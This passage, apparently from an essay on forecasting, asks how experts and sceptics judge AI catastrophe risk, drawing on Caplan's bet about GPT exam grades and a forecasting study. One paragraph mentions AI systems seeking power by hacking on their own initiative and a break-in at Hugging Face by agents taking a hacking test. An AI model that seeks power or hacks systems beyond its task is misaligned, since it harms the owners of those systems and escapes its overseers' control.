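One way to tell whether a person is following the evidence is to ask her to name in advance an observation that would change her mind, and by how much. Caplan's bet is a good example because it specifies the exams, the grade and the date. Writing the answer down also keeps people from misremembering it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who worked on the 2023 study, had found in earlier research that when an event happened, experts tended to remember predicting it with a higher probability than they had actually given.

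A person can pass this test by naming something she is almost certain never to see. The sceptics in Rosenberg's study said they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second deadlier than the first. But they gave this only about a 1 in 400 chance, so they thought it unlikely that they would have to change their estimate.

People are also bad at predicting their own reactions. After ten minutes on the question about two disasters, concerned participants expected to put the risk of catastrophe at 37 per cent after such disasters. After about an hour on nearly the same question, they expected to put it at 17 per cent, below their starting forecast, perhaps because some thought governments would respond. Many had also said that particular AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, yet several lowered their forecasts within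 weeks when politicians began paying attention.

Even a well-chosen observation can be hard to recognise. One of the questions that mattered most to the sceptics was whether developers would disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power, for example by hacking on its own initiative. The break-in at Hugging Face is hard to classify because a judge would have to decide whether agents taking a hacking test had acted on their own initiative, and whether OpenAI's pause in training counts as disabling a system. The two groups would probably be tempted to answer differently.

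The other test is whether a person holds claims she likes to the same standard as claims she dislikes. The concerned participants often said that past cases were a poor guide to something as new as AI, but they used a past case themselves when they cited the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The sceptics distrusted people who extended trends in AI, but they also extended a trend when they expected the world to go on changing slowly. Both groups should either accept such reasoning from their opponents or explain why their own case is different.

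Sometimes people have a good reason to check one result more carefully than another, even if it looks like bias. Caplan accepted ChatGPT's D at once but checked GPT-4's A with a second exam. He was right to check the A more carefully, because leaked answers can raise a grade but can hardly lower one.

A person can also apply a bad standard consistently. Someone who rejects every argument with more than two theoretical steps will treat optimists and pessimists about AI alike, but in 1930 he would have had to reject the calculation that a two-stage rocket could reach orbit.
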